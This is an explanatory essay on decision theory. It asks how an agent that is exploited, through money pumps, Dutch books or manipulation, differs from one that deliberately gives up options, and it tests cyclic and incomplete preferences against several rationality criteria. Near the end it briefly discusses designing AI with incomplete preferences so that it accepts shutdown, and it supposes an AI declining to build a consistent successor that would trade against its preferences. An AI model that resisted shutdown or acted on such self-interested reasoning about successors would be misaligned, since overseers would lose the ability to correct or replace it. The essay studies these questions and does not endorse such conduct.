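# Telling an exploited agent from one that gives up control by choice

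## What exploitation and surrender of control mean, and how they might be told apart

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Decision theorists have long tested rules for choosing by asking whether a clever opponent could take money from anyone who follows them. An agent that loses money this way seems flawed. But an agent can also end up with less money, or less control over what happens later, because it gave up an option on purpose, sometimes for good reason. The two kinds of agent can end up with similar results, and decision theorists disagree about which formal test tells them apart.

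An agent that was exploited and one that gave up control by choice can look the same afterward. Suppose two agents each own a locked safe and no longer have the key. A visitor nagged the first agent for a week, made it doubt its own judgment, and talked it into handing over the key. The second agent, alone and after some thought, melted its key down. Someone who sees only that neither owner can open its safe can't tell which one was exploited. They would need to know what each agent wanted and believed, and what else it could have done.

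### The safe as a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching diagram of a decision problem. At a choice node the agent picks the branch, at a chance node chance determines the branch, and every path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies the agent's choice at each choice node it could reach while following the plan. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) takes a final outcome to be a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares how it got its money, the outcome includes that too.

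Suppose the safe has two drawers, each with its own key, and the agent may empty only one of them. It prefers what is in the first drawer. A utility function puts numbers on such preferences, say 10 for the first drawer and 6 for the second. When the agent is unsure what an act will lead to, it can weigh each possible outcome by its probability and add up:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{w} p(w \text{ if } a)\,u(w)$$

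If the second drawer holds something worth 6 with probability 3/4 and something worth 14 with probability 1/4, opening it blind has an expected utility of 4.5 + 3.5 = 8. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) explains that decision theorists disagree about which probability to use in this calculation. Some use the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act, while others use a probability that reflects only what the act would cause. Both give the same result for the drawers.

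An agent with foresight works through the tree by backward induction. It predicts what it will do at the last choice, then uses that prediction to work out the choice before it. So before deciding whether to keep a key, it predicts which drawer it will open if it still has both keys. A sophisticated agent gets this prediction right, while a naive agent picks the plan it likes best and wrongly expects to keep to it.

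### What the terms cover

Exploiting an agent means profiting from how it chooses while leaving it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose a benefactor will give an agent any whole number of coins it names, an example Meacham uses for a different purpose. Whatever number the agent names, it passes up a sure benefit, because it could have named a larger one, but nobody has exploited it. Gustafsson insists on distinguishing exploitation from passing up a sure benefit, because otherwise perfectly sensible agents would count as irrational in problems with endlessly improving offers. Gustafsson defends the narrower principle that a rational agent who knows what decision problem it faces does not pay for something it could have kept for free by walking away. The standard example is a money pump, a series of acceptable trades that ends in such a payment.

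Manipulation is harder to define. Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, places it between rational persuasion and coercion, and notes that some accounts treat it as trickery and others as pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists typical tactics, including continual nagging and making someone doubt her own judgment so that she relies on the manipulator's advice. The visitor used both tactics. In the cases ahead, manipulation means, more broadly, that another party steers an agent's choices by shaping its offers, beliefs or preferences. Manipulation in this sense need not be exploitation, since a friend might nag someone into a decision that is good for her.

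An agent surrenders influence when it deliberately removes options it would otherwise have later. This is one kind of commitment, which is any step that rules out a later choice or attaches a penalty to it. Meacham distinguishes two things people mean when they say an agent binds itself. In the first, the agent has an extra act available now that takes it straight to where some plan would have led. In the second, it has extra willpower and carries out whatever it planned. Melting the key to a locked drawer is an example of the first. The agent needs no willpower afterwards, because the drawer will stay locked even if the agent changes its mind.

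These categories overlap. If the visitor had persuaded the first agent to melt the key itself, the agent would have surrendered influence deliberately while being manipulated. So knowing who destroyed the key isn't enough to tell the two apart.

### Losing to someone and choosing badly

People often confuse whether an agent lost to an adversary with whether it chose irrationally. The first depends on what happened between the two parties, and the second on how the agent's choices fitted its own preferences and beliefs. The difference is easiest to see when the adversary is given more information.

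Suppose a sealed box holds 10 or nothing, with even odds as far as the agent can tell. The box is worth 5 to it in expectation, so it gladly sells for 6. The buyer, however, has peeked, and makes the offer only when the box is full. Every sale costs the agent 4, and an onlooker who counts the money would call it a victim. But it did nothing irrational. It took the better side of the trade by every piece of evidence it had. (If it knew that the buyer had peeked, the case would change, since the offer itself would then be evidence of a full box and 6 would be a poor price.)

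For this reason, people who use exploitation as a sign of irrationality limit what the exploiter may know. Gustafsson requires that the exploiter not rely on any knowledge about what will happen that the agent lacks, and that the agent know the whole set-up in advance. Armendt, in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, sets a similar limit on the "cunning bettor" of betting arguments, who knows the odds the agent has announced but has no information about the world that the agent lacks.

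Even with that limit in place, an agent can face a guaranteed loss. Suppose it will pay 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if the box is full, and 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if the box is empty. A bettor who has never seen the box can sell the agent both. The agent pays 1.2, collects 1, and loses 0.2 whatever the box contains. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together guarantee it a loss. The bettor needed to know only the agent's prices, so the fault must lie in those prices or in the agent's readiness to trade at them.

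Even here, the loss is better read as a symptom of the agent's underlying fault, which is that its confidence in two possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, adds up to 1.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the agent could refuse to bet, and that someone who took the other side of the same two bets would give it a sure gain. The mere possibility of meeting a bettor who would exploit it doesn't make an agent irrational. The encyclopedia also discusses a bettor who exploits a complicated logical truth. An agent that gives an unproved theorem even odds will certainly lose to anyone who bets on the theorem, but even odds may be just what its evidence supports. The rule that the adversary should know no more than the agent should therefore cover mathematics as well as the contents of boxes.

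Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, think an agent can lose even when no one is better informed, its preferences don't change and none of its choices is irrational. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. In Meacham's numerical version, the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on, but if she takes infinitely many she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Eve knows all this and believes that taking one piece doesn't affect whether she takes the others. Each piece is then worth taking, because refusing it won't save her if she takes infinitely many others, and taking it won't get her expelled if she doesn't. She takes them all and ends at 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing them all would have left her at 0.

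Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Eve has done nothing wrong. They argue that agents make decisions one at a time, and that an agent whose every choice is rational is beyond reproach. Agents like Eve may be punished, they write, "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind." Gustafsson accepts much the same link between a sequence and its parts, but infers from an irrational sequence of choices that something was wrong with a choice in it, or with the preferences and beliefs behind it. Gustafsson also argues that agents with foresight escape exploitation in infinite series of trades. That argument works where the agent can end the series by refusing an offer. Eve can't, because Satan goes on to the next piece whatever she says.

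Meacham resists this excuse. It rests on what he calls the Binding Principle, the idea that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He objects partly because the principle applies well beyond the apple case, to several other disputes between theories of choice, and partly because it resembles an older principle about choosing by lottery, which he finds faulty for similar reasons. Everyone in this dispute accepts that Eve loses, but they disagree about whether her loss counts against the theory she followed, a question that money alone can't settle.

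### Why an extra option cannot hurt a simple agent

Eve would pay handsomely to be rid of most of her options. For an ordinary agent with finitely many choices this would be strange, and the reason takes three lines. Let $A$ be a set of options and $B$ a larger set that contains everything in $A$. Let $a^*$ be the best option in $A$. Since $a^*$ is also in $B$, the best option in $B$ is at least as good as $a^*$:

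$$\max_{x\in A}u(x)\;\le\;\max_{x\in B}u(x)$$

In *Temptation*, a survey of models of agents who restrict their own future behaviour, the economists Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) express the same idea in terms of menus, the sets of options from which an agent will choose later. A standard agent values a menu by its best element, so it obeys an axiom due to David Kreps: if menu $x$ is at least as good as menu $y$, then the two menus combined are exactly as good as $x$. An agent that strictly prefers a menu to a larger one containing it breaks this axiom, because the two combined are just the larger menu, which should then be as good as the smaller.

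In the drawer example, the agent holds both keys, opens the first drawer and gets 10. A locksmith offers to take away the key to the second drawer permanently for a fee of 1. If the agent accepts, it still opens the first drawer but ends up with 10 − 1 = 9. It gains nothing by paying, because it could have kept the key, ignored the second drawer and had 10.

A little uncertainty makes the locksmith's offer worse. If, as before, the second drawer holds 6 with probability 3/4 and 14 with probability 1/4, and the agent learns which before it chooses, then with both keys it opens the first drawer three times in four and the second otherwise, for an expected 7.5 + 3.5 = 11. With only the first drawer's key, it gets 10. The spare key is therefore worth 1, even though the second drawer alone is worth only 8 in expectation. Uncertainty about one's own tastes has a similar effect. *Contingent preference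 for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) starts from an agent that doesn't know what it will want later and so never objects to having more options.

The proof extends from single choices to plans. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, write the best attainable result in a decision problem as the maximum of expected utility over all policies, a policy being a rule from what the agent observes to what it does. Taking options away from a later choice only deletes policies from the list, so the maximum can't rise. (The same goes for taking away an observation, since the agent could always have ignored it.)

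An agent that acts over time must also carry out the best policy. Suppose it starts on the best plan and, at some node it has a positive chance of reaching, finds a continuation it likes better. Including that continuation from the start would have raised the plan's expected utility by the size of the gain times the chance of reaching the node, which is impossible if the plan was already the best one. So an agent whose utilities stay fixed, and whose beliefs change only by taking in evidence in the ordinary way, will later want to do what it wanted itself to do from the beginning. This argument doesn't apply to Eve, because she has no best plan. For any finite number of pieces she plans to take, one more would be better, and if she always takes one more, she ends up taking infinitely many.

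The power to melt a key is itself an option, so by the same proof, having it can't hurt a simple agent, though the agent has no use for it.

### Where the proof gives way

A real agent can have a reason to give up a key, because the proof assumes that the value of each drawer stays the same whichever keys the agent holds. That assumption fails if other parties react to the agent's options. For example, a thief may threaten an owner because the owner can open the safe, and then the first drawer is worth less to someone with two keys than to someone with one. In such cases, an agent can be better off with fewer options.

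The agent's later preferences may also differ from its present ones. Suppose it now values the first drawer at 10 and the second at 6, but knows that by evening it will crave what is in the second. By its present values, keeping both keys will get it 6, while paying the locksmith will get it 9 after the fee. It should be willing to pay any fee below 4. The figures are the same if its preferences will stay fixed but its beliefs will become false, for instance because a persuasive caller will convince it this afternoon that the second drawer holds 20. In both cases the agent fears its own later choice, but for different reasons, and an observer who saw only the payment could not tell which reason applied.

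Holding or using options may also cost something. If guarding the second key costs 2, an agent that keeps it and opens the first drawer ends with 8, while one that pays 1 to get rid of it ends with 9. Options can demand attention too. The economist Dean Spears models an agent that never considers everything on offer. A longer menu can shrink the part it does consider, so the agent may do worse with more options. This agent can strictly prefer each of two menus to their combination. That distinguishes it from the agents in the main models of temptation that Lipman and Pesendorfer survey, which rank the combination between the two menus or level with one of them.

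Finally, an agent might value having fewer options. Perhaps it wants to be unable to open the second drawer. Then "the first drawer, with no key to the second" is a different outcome from "the first drawer, with a key to the second", and may be worth more than 10. This explanation is coherent, but if an observer may always split outcomes this finely, no pattern of choice will ever count as a mistake, because some preference can be found to fit it. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. That seems right but incomplete, because the hard part is judging what it is reasonable to care about, and no theorem settles that.

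### Three tests, tried on the key

An agent fails the sure-loss test if its choices leave it worse off in every state than another available plan would. It fails the time-consistency test if it would give something up now to restrict its later choices. A policy passes the third test, ex ante optimality, if no other available policy has a higher expected value, judged before the agent learns anything.

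In the plain version of the story, where the drawers are worth 10 and 6 and nothing else matters, the agent that pays the locksmith 1 fails all three tests. It ends up with 9 in every state of the world when it could have had 10, and it paid to narrow its choices. One test would be enough if every case were like this, but the tests can disagree in other cases.

The agent whose visitor talked it out of the spare key got nothing in return, though the key was worth 1 in expectation. It passes the sure-loss test because three times in four it would never have used the key, and in those states it is no worse off. But it fails on ex ante optimality because, by the beliefs it held before the visitor called, it swapped a policy worth 11 for one worth 10. Whether it passes the time-consistency test depends on why it gave up the key. If the visitor convinced it that it was better off without the key,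 it would perhaps pay to lose it, and so it fails. If it handed the key over expecting to get it back, it didn't want to narrow its options, and so it passes, though it is just as much a victim.

The agent that fears its evening craving and pays to have the key removed is harder to judge. It fails the time-consistency test, but whether it fails the other two depends on what "could have followed" and "available" mean in their definitions. If it could have followed a plan to keep both keys and open the first drawer, then it gave up a certain gain of 1. If its evening self would never have gone along with that plan, the alternative to paying was 6, and 9 was the best it could get. Gustafsson counts a plan as available when the agent can intentionally follow it, and considers a similar objection, that an agent can't be blamed for missing a result it couldn't make its later self deliver. The reply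 is that the first choice may well be rational, and that the criticism is aimed at the preferences that made it necessary. Applied to the safe, this would mean that paying the locksmith was sensible and that any fault lies in the mismatch between the agent's morning and evening preferences, which is more plausible than calling the fee a blunder.

The most precise statement of the time-consistency test comes from work on artificial agents. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, builds on a definition from his earlier post. An agent is time-inconsistent between two times if, at the earlier one, it would give up a positive amount of reward to constrain its possible choices at the later one. Armstrong worries that the environment can extract free reward from such an agent without benefiting it. He expects agents to be time-consistent except in cases involving game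 theory or anthropics. Game theory covers the thief and any other party that responds to what the agent is able to do. Anthropics is reasoning about one's own existence and place in the world, as when an agent must allow for copies of itself in the same position.

The two exceptions don't cover everything that can go wrong with the proof. An agent that pays 1 to get rid of a key that costs 2 to guard fails Armstrong's definition as written, even though it is only avoiding a larger cost. A failure also doesn't always mean that somebody has taken advantage of the agent. The locksmith collects the same fee from the agent in the plain case and from the agent with the craving, but he leaves the first worse off by its own preferences and the second better off, so only the first fits the definition of exploitation.

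Armstrong concludes that maximising reward is not enough to make an agent time-consistent in practice. An agent that maximises an ordinary reward function, one that depends only on the states of the world it passes through, has no interest in constraining its later actions, but a constraint can be described in two ways. Melting the key can count as deleting the action "open the second drawer" from the agent's list, or as moving the world into a state where the agent still has that action but nothing happens when it tries. Under the second description the list never shrinks, so the agent passes the test without changing its behaviour. Anyone who applies the test to the key therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as a lost option, and should base that decision on what the agent can still bring about.

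## A trader with cyclic or incomplete preferences

Suppose a trader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Philosophers call such preferences cyclic, and they can arise from ordinary tastes. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example in which A, B and C are cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. The trader can't taste a difference of one lump, and when it tastes no difference it prefers less sugar, so it prefers A to B and B to C. But it can taste a difference of two lumps, and it likes sweeter coffee, so it prefers C to A.

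The trader starts with A, and a dealer offers it three swaps at a price of 1 each. The trader pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, because each time it prefers the new item by enough to be worth the price. It ends up with A again but has lost 3, and the dealer can repeat the swaps. The pump would also work with a single payment. If the first two swaps are free and the third costs 1, the trader ends up with A-minus, which is A with 1 less in money.

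This trader fails the sure-loss test, because by refusing every offer it would have had A and all its money in every state of the world. But the test needs careful handling here. By the trader's own ranking, anything it ends up with is worse than something else it could have had. Even if it keeps A and pays nothing, it has passed up C. Read literally, the test is one this trader fails whatever it does. It picks out a real loss only if "worse off" means having the same thing and less money. Ex ante optimality is no help either, because it compares policies by their expected value, and no utility function can satisfy

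$$u(A)>u(B)>u(C)>u(A)$$

The trader passes the time-consistency test because it judges each swap as if it would never face another, so it sees no reason to pay to limit its later choices.

### A pump that works despite foresight

A trader that knows about all three offers in advance can protect itself by backward induction. It predicts that if it ever holds B, it will pay to get back to A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave it with A after paying 3 in total. It prefers having C after paying 1, assuming that small payments don't change its ranking of the cups, so it makes only the first swap. That swap is an ordinary purchase, because the trader pays 1 for something it prefers to what it started with.

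In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a pump that gets around this defence. The dealer repeats any offer the trader refuses, up to three offers in all, and backward induction then leads the trader to accept every one. But this reasoning has a weak point. To decide about the first offer, the trader has to predict what it would do after refusing. If refusing is irrational, a trader that has refused has already made one mistake and might well make more. Once it expects those mistakes, it may no longer have a reason to accept the first offer.

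Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, remove the weak point by putting the payment first. The trader again starts with A, and it knows that the dealer will make up to three offers:

| Offer | If the trader accepts | If the trader refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It pays 1, keeps A, and trading ends | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | It swaps A for B, and trading ends | It gets offer 3 |
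| 3 | It swaps A for C, and trading ends | It keeps A and pays nothing |

At the third offer the trader would take C, which it prefers to A. So the second offer is a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A-minus and B. It prefers A-minus, so it pays 1 for a cup it could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Under backward induction, the trader should accept every offer, and accepting any offer ends the trading. This lets Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue by contradiction that the trader must accept the first offer. Suppose it were rational to refuse. Then the trader would still be rational at the second offer, and would still trust itself. If it were rational to refuse that offer too, the trader could count on taking C at the third, so refusing the second would mean choosing C over B, which is against its preferences. So it must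 accept the second offer and take B. But then refusing the first offer means choosing B over A-minus, which is also against its preferences, so refusing the first offer is not rational.

This argument assumes that the trader is rational and trusts itself, but only at points it can reach by choosing rationally. The argument therefore doesn't depend on what the trader would do after an irrational choice.

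The loss can also be large. Suppose a one-cent difference never changes how the trader ranks two neighbouring options in the cycle, however much the trader has already paid. The dealer can then set up a long chain of offers, each costing one cent more than the next. Reasoning backward from the last offer, the trader pays more than a million dollars at the first offer to keep A.

### Paying to be left alone

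The first offer in this pump is to stop trading. A trader that accepts it pays 1 to get rid of its own later options, so it fails the time-consistency test. To an onlooker, this would look much like the safe's owner paying the locksmith. But the owner, who had the evening craving, had preferences that were going to change, while the trader's preferences are the same at all three offers.

Gustafsson uses this point against the philosopher Brian Hedden, who compares an agent's earlier and later selves to the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but when both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Nobody concludes that the players are irrational, so perhaps the trader isn't irrational either. Gustafsson replies that the players fail to cooperate because they want different things, whereas the trader wants the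 same thing throughout and knows what it has already done. Its earlier and later selves should therefore be able to coordinate, and only the cycle in its preferences stops them.

Suppose that somebody other than the dealer sells the way out. Before the first offer, a locksmith offers to bar the trader from all trading for a fee of 0.5. The trader accepts, because A less 0.5 is better than A less 1, and the dealer earns nothing. The trader still fails the sure-loss test, since it could have refused every offer and kept its 0.5. But the locksmith has saved it 0.5, and it would be strange to call him an exploiter. The dealer could defend himself in a similar way, since the trader prefers paying him 1 to ending up with B. Unlike the locksmith, though, the dealer created the danger he sells protection from. If he had stayed away, the trader would have had A without paying anything.

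If the bar on trading is free, the trader keeps A and all its money, and nobody profits. The trader still fails the time-consistency test because it would have paid for the bar if necessary.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggests that a trader with cyclic preferences could regulate itself instead. Where possible, it would avoid any step that might lead to an outcome it would have rejected in a free choice from everything on offer at the start. A-minus is such an outcome, so the trader refuses the first offer. Gustafsson answers that the argument by contradiction still shows the refusal to be irrational, and adds a pump that self-regulation can't stop. The trader holds a lottery ticket that gives it A, B or C with equal chances. After the draw, the dealer will offer it whichever cup it prefers to the one it won, for 2, and the trader knows it will accept. Swapping A for C, B for A and C for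 B leaves the odds unchanged, so the trader effectively holds the same ticket with 2 less. Before the draw, the dealer offers to go away for 1. The trader would have rejected both losing 1 and losing 2 at the start, so it can't use its rule to choose between them, and it pays the 1.

### Keeping to a plan without a lock

Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed, is meant to protect the trader without a lock. The trader adopts a plan and keeps to it, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan. Faced with Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's three offers, it plans to refuse them all, does so, and ends with A and its money. It would gain nothing from a bar on trading, so it also passes the time-consistency test.

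In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks how the trader manages this at the third offer, when it holds A, prefers C and can have C for free. It could refuse C against its own preference, but Gustafsson argues that refusing is irrational if the trader's ranking covers everything it cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier defends such refusals, arguing that the trader does better by carrying out the plan than it would have done without adopting it. Gustafsson replies that by the third offer, the trader can no longer choose never to have adopted the plan. It can only choose between A and C, and it prefers C.

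This reply relies on a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. People who believe in resolute choice will reject the principle, so it can't settle the matter alone. Gustafsson also argues that the trader can't get what it wants by less drastic means.

Suppose that adopting the plan changes the trader's preferences, so that by the third offer it prefers A to C. It then keeps its money, but only by giving up its cyclic preferences, and the money pump was meant to show that it should give them up. Or suppose that adopting the plan makes the trader unable to accept C. Gustafsson doubts that planning works like this, since someone who has made a plan can usually still break it. A plan that did work like this would be a way for the trader to bind itself, which the original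 problem didn't include as an option. Anyone who adds that option can also set a price for it, and if the price is more than 1, the trader will pay the dealer instead.

The trader might also care about keeping to its plans for its own sake. It would then be choosing between A with its plan kept and C with its plan broken, and it could consistently prefer the former. Gustafsson thinks this preference is irrational, because the reasons for the plan no longer apply by the third offer, and having made a plan is not in itself a reason to carry it out.

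An example from the economist Mark Machina supports the opposite view. A mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than pick a child herself. Before the toss she is indifferent between the children, but after the coin comes down for Abigail, she prefers to give Abigail the treat. She seems to be taking account of a part of the tree she can no longer reach. Gustafsson answers that she cares about fairness, and that a treat fairly won is a different outcome from one given arbitrarily. That is convincing about the mother, but it means the case against this kind of resolute trader rests on a judgment that fairness is worth caring about and constancy isn't. Someone who values keeping their word could reasonably disagree.

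### When two things can't be ranked

A trader can also lose money without any cycle in its preferences. Suppose it owns an antique watch, A, and could have a violin, B. It has compared them carefully and ranks neither above the other. It isn't indifferent between them, because if it were, taking 1 in cash away from either option would make it prefer the other. The trader prefers A to A-minus, the watch with 1 less in cash, but ranks neither A-minus nor B above the other. Its preferences are incomplete, because completeness requires that for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.

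The dealer offers to swap the watch for the violin, and then the violin for the watch at a price of 1. Neither swap goes against the trader's preferences. If the trader makes both, it has A-minus when it could have had A, so it fails the sure-loss test.

Gustafsson points out that this is a poor scheme for the dealer, because the trader's preferences don't require it to accept either offer, whereas the cyclic trader's preferences favoured every swap. If the trader tosses a coin to decide on each offer, it keeps the watch with probability 1/2, ends up with the violin with probability 1/4, and loses 1 with probability 1/4. The dealer is therefore as likely to end up with the watch instead of the violin as to make any money.

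When the trader makes both swaps, the dealer gains 1 from the trader, who ends up worse off by its own ranking, so this is a small case of exploitation. Yet each choice was permissible given the trader's preferences. The fault seems to lie in making the two choices as if they were unrelated. The trader could also have protected itself without paying, either by keeping the watch or by stopping after one swap.

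Gustafsson places the mistake in the first swap. By the second, the unspoilt watch is gone, so a trader that takes A-minus over the violin isn't turning down anything it prefers. A cautious trader would refuse the first swap, because giving up the unspoilt watch risks ending with A-minus and offers no chance of anything the trader ranks above that watch.

That caution stops the two-swap pump, but the dealer can exploit it with four offers. Accepting any of them ends the trading:

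1. Keep the watch and pay 1.
2. Keep the watch and pay 2.
3. Swap the watch for the violin.
4. Swap the watch for the violin and pay 1.

At the fourth offer, the trader might accept or refuse. If it refuses the third, it therefore risks paying 1 for the violin when it could have had it free, and it can't get anything it prefers to the violin. So it would accept the third offer. At the second, it has to choose between the watch at a cost of 2 and the violin, and it might choose either. If it refuses the first offer, it therefore risks paying 2 for the watch instead of 1, with no chance of getting anything it would prefer to the watch at a cost of 1. So it accepts the first offer and pays 1 to be left alone, although it could have kept the watch for nothing by refusing all four offers.

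### Remembering what was turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that a trader should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This rule blocks both pumps. A trader that has given up the watch for the violin won't pay 1 to get the watch back. With the four offers, once it has refused to pay 1 for the watch, it can't pay 2. Once it has turned down the free violin, it can't pay 1 for the violin. So it can refuse the first offer knowing that it will keep all its money and end up with either the watch or the violin.

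The rule never makes the trader choose against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can work backward from them. Suppose it turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. It would have turned down X only if at least one of Y and Z was not worse than X. If the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, it forces a choice against the trader's preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so the trader would not have turned down X.

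The guarantee fails without advance knowledge. If the trader swaps the watch for the violin and then unexpectedly has to give up the violin for the watch at a cost of 1 or of 2, it can't obey the rule. The rule also makes the trader's choices depend on its past. If two traders with the same preferences are choosing between the violin and the watch at a cost of 1, the one that used to own the watch has to keep the violin, but the one that never owned it may choose either.

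Gustafsson objected to this dependence in a reply to Thornley. Even if the trader remembers the watch, when it chooses between the violin and A-minus it has no reason to care that it could once have had A, because nothing it can choose now is better than A-minus. The objection again relies on Decision-Tree Separability, which is less persuasive here than it was against the cyclic trader. A resolute trader with cyclic preferences has to refuse C while preferring it. The owner of the violin has no preference either way and has to decide somehow, so it gives up nothing by basing the decision on its past.

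In his book, Gustafsson comes close to granting this. He accepts that following a plan as long as one doesn't prefer to drop it never requires a choice against one's preferences. He objects to calling this approach a requirement of rationality, since it is hard to see what would be irrational about dropping the plan. But the approach protects a trader's money just as well if rationality doesn't require it. Gustafsson would still fault the first swap, even if the trader were certain that it would keep the violin afterwards, and admits that this may seem puzzling. This is the least convincing step in the argument, because such a trader runs no risk of ending with A-minus.

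### What the coherence theorems prove

Thornley's rule comes from a dispute about artificial intelligence. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow plans that are worse for it than other available plans. Since a very capable system would avoid such plans, they concluded that it would maximise expected utility.

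Thornley argues that there are no such theorems. The best-known candidate, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, shows that expected utility represents an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, but it does not concern losses. Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not how it ranks items such as watches and violins. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, connects expected utility with avoiding inferior policies, but it assumes complete preferences.

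Money-pump arguments could fill the gap, but they depend on premises such as Decision-Tree Separability, which a trader with a good memory can reject. Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity and for independence also assume completeness, so they lose a premise if the pump for completeness fails. (The pump against cycles of strict preference doesn't need it.)

Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that an agent can violate continuity without facing a guaranteed loss. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, but prefers B for sure to any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 0.01% or any smaller one. That may be foolish, but the penny removes a risk of C, so the agent has no guaranteed loss. Gustafsson also calls the argument for continuity only almost a money pump. So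 even if every other money pump works, an agent can avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility.

Some critics largely agreed with Thornley about the mathematics but replied that Thornley was making too much of loose wording, since a summary in plain English can't list all of a theorem's conditions. But completeness is the condition in dispute, and a summary that leaves it out makes the conclusion look much better supported than it is.

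### Whether the gaps can last

Thornley wants to build AI systems with incomplete preferences so that they will let people shut them down, which would work only if those preferences stay incomplete. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) defends the idea with a set of proofs. The proofs build on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), which argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. This condition rules out the cycle with the coffee cups.

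Petersen's agent considers the plans still open to it, drops those its preferences rule out, and picks any remaining plan that wasn't worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that such an agent never ends up with a sure loss, whether by force or by accident. The proof for a naive agent requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The result holds without that restriction for an agent that uses a suitable form of backward induction.

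Critics worried that such an agent would in effect end up with complete preferences. Once it has given up the watch for the violin, it refuses to take the watch back at a cost of 1, as if it preferred the violin, and every further choice could close another gap in its preferences. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have picked the water. Petersen also proves that some gaps always remain for agents that meet options they had never thought of. A critic can still object that an agent that knows all its options narrows its choices anyway, just earlier, when it picks a plan. Whether that matters depends on whether one wanted the agent to be free at the start or at every later step.

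Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences would want to make them complete. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy most and John likes it least, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. They get stuck with mushroom because John vetoes the swap to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes the swap to pepperoni.

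So they sign a contract. With some probability John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and with some probability David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They set the probabilities so that anchovy is as likely as before. Suppose the contract shifts a probability of 0.1 from mushroom to anchovy and another 0.1 from anchovy to pepperoni. The net effect is to shift 0.1 from mushroom to pepperoni. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, each man gets 1 more unit of utility from pepperoni than from mushroom, so each gains 0.1 in expectation.

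Here each man gives up influence for a good reason, and nobody exploits him. The pair would give something up now to limit their later vetoes, so they fail the time-consistency test, and without the contract they also fall short of ex ante optimality. But they suffer no sure loss, because the contract benefits them only in expectation. That benefit also depends on their agreeing about which offers are likely, and it arises only if they would otherwise veto swaps one at a time without looking ahead. An agent that plans as Petersen describes would accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni if it knew that both offers were coming. The example is therefore a stronger objection to refusing every swap one doesn't positively prefer than to having incomplete preferences.

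### Whether capable agents must avoid exploitation

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness is a good guide to how advanced AI systems will behave, but doubts that such systems will avoid every money pump. Company boards face fierce competition, and many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board as a whole has cyclic preferences, like the trader with the coffee. Such boards survive, perhaps because hardly anyone is in a position to exploit them. An exploiter would have to know the board's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to offer.

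Gustafsson would not accept this as a defence of the board, because he thinks whether preferences are rational can't depend on the luck of never meeting a dealer. But Bales is predicting what capable agents will be like, so it matters how often they meet dealers.

Full protection can also take more computation than any real system has, because the system must check every choice against a complete and consistent ranking. A developer could put the same effort into improving the system in other ways. A system with cyclic preferences might even have reason not to build a consistent successor. If it prefers C to A and its successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the original system considers a worse outcome. Bales concludes that pressure to be competent will probably push AI systems toward avoiding money pumps, mostly in the situations they are likely to meet, without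 making them immune.

Bales also observes that people seldom exploit one another with money pumps. They use threats, false information or superior knowledge, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. A dealer cannot use a money pump on a trader with a complete and consistent ranking of the three cups of coffee, but he can still take its money by threatening it or lying about what is in the cups.

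## A guard who destroys the key to the safe

Unlike the trader in a money pump, a robber's victim can't keep everything by refusing, because the robber will harm her for it. But she may be able to protect herself by making sure, before he arrives, that she can't give him what he wants.

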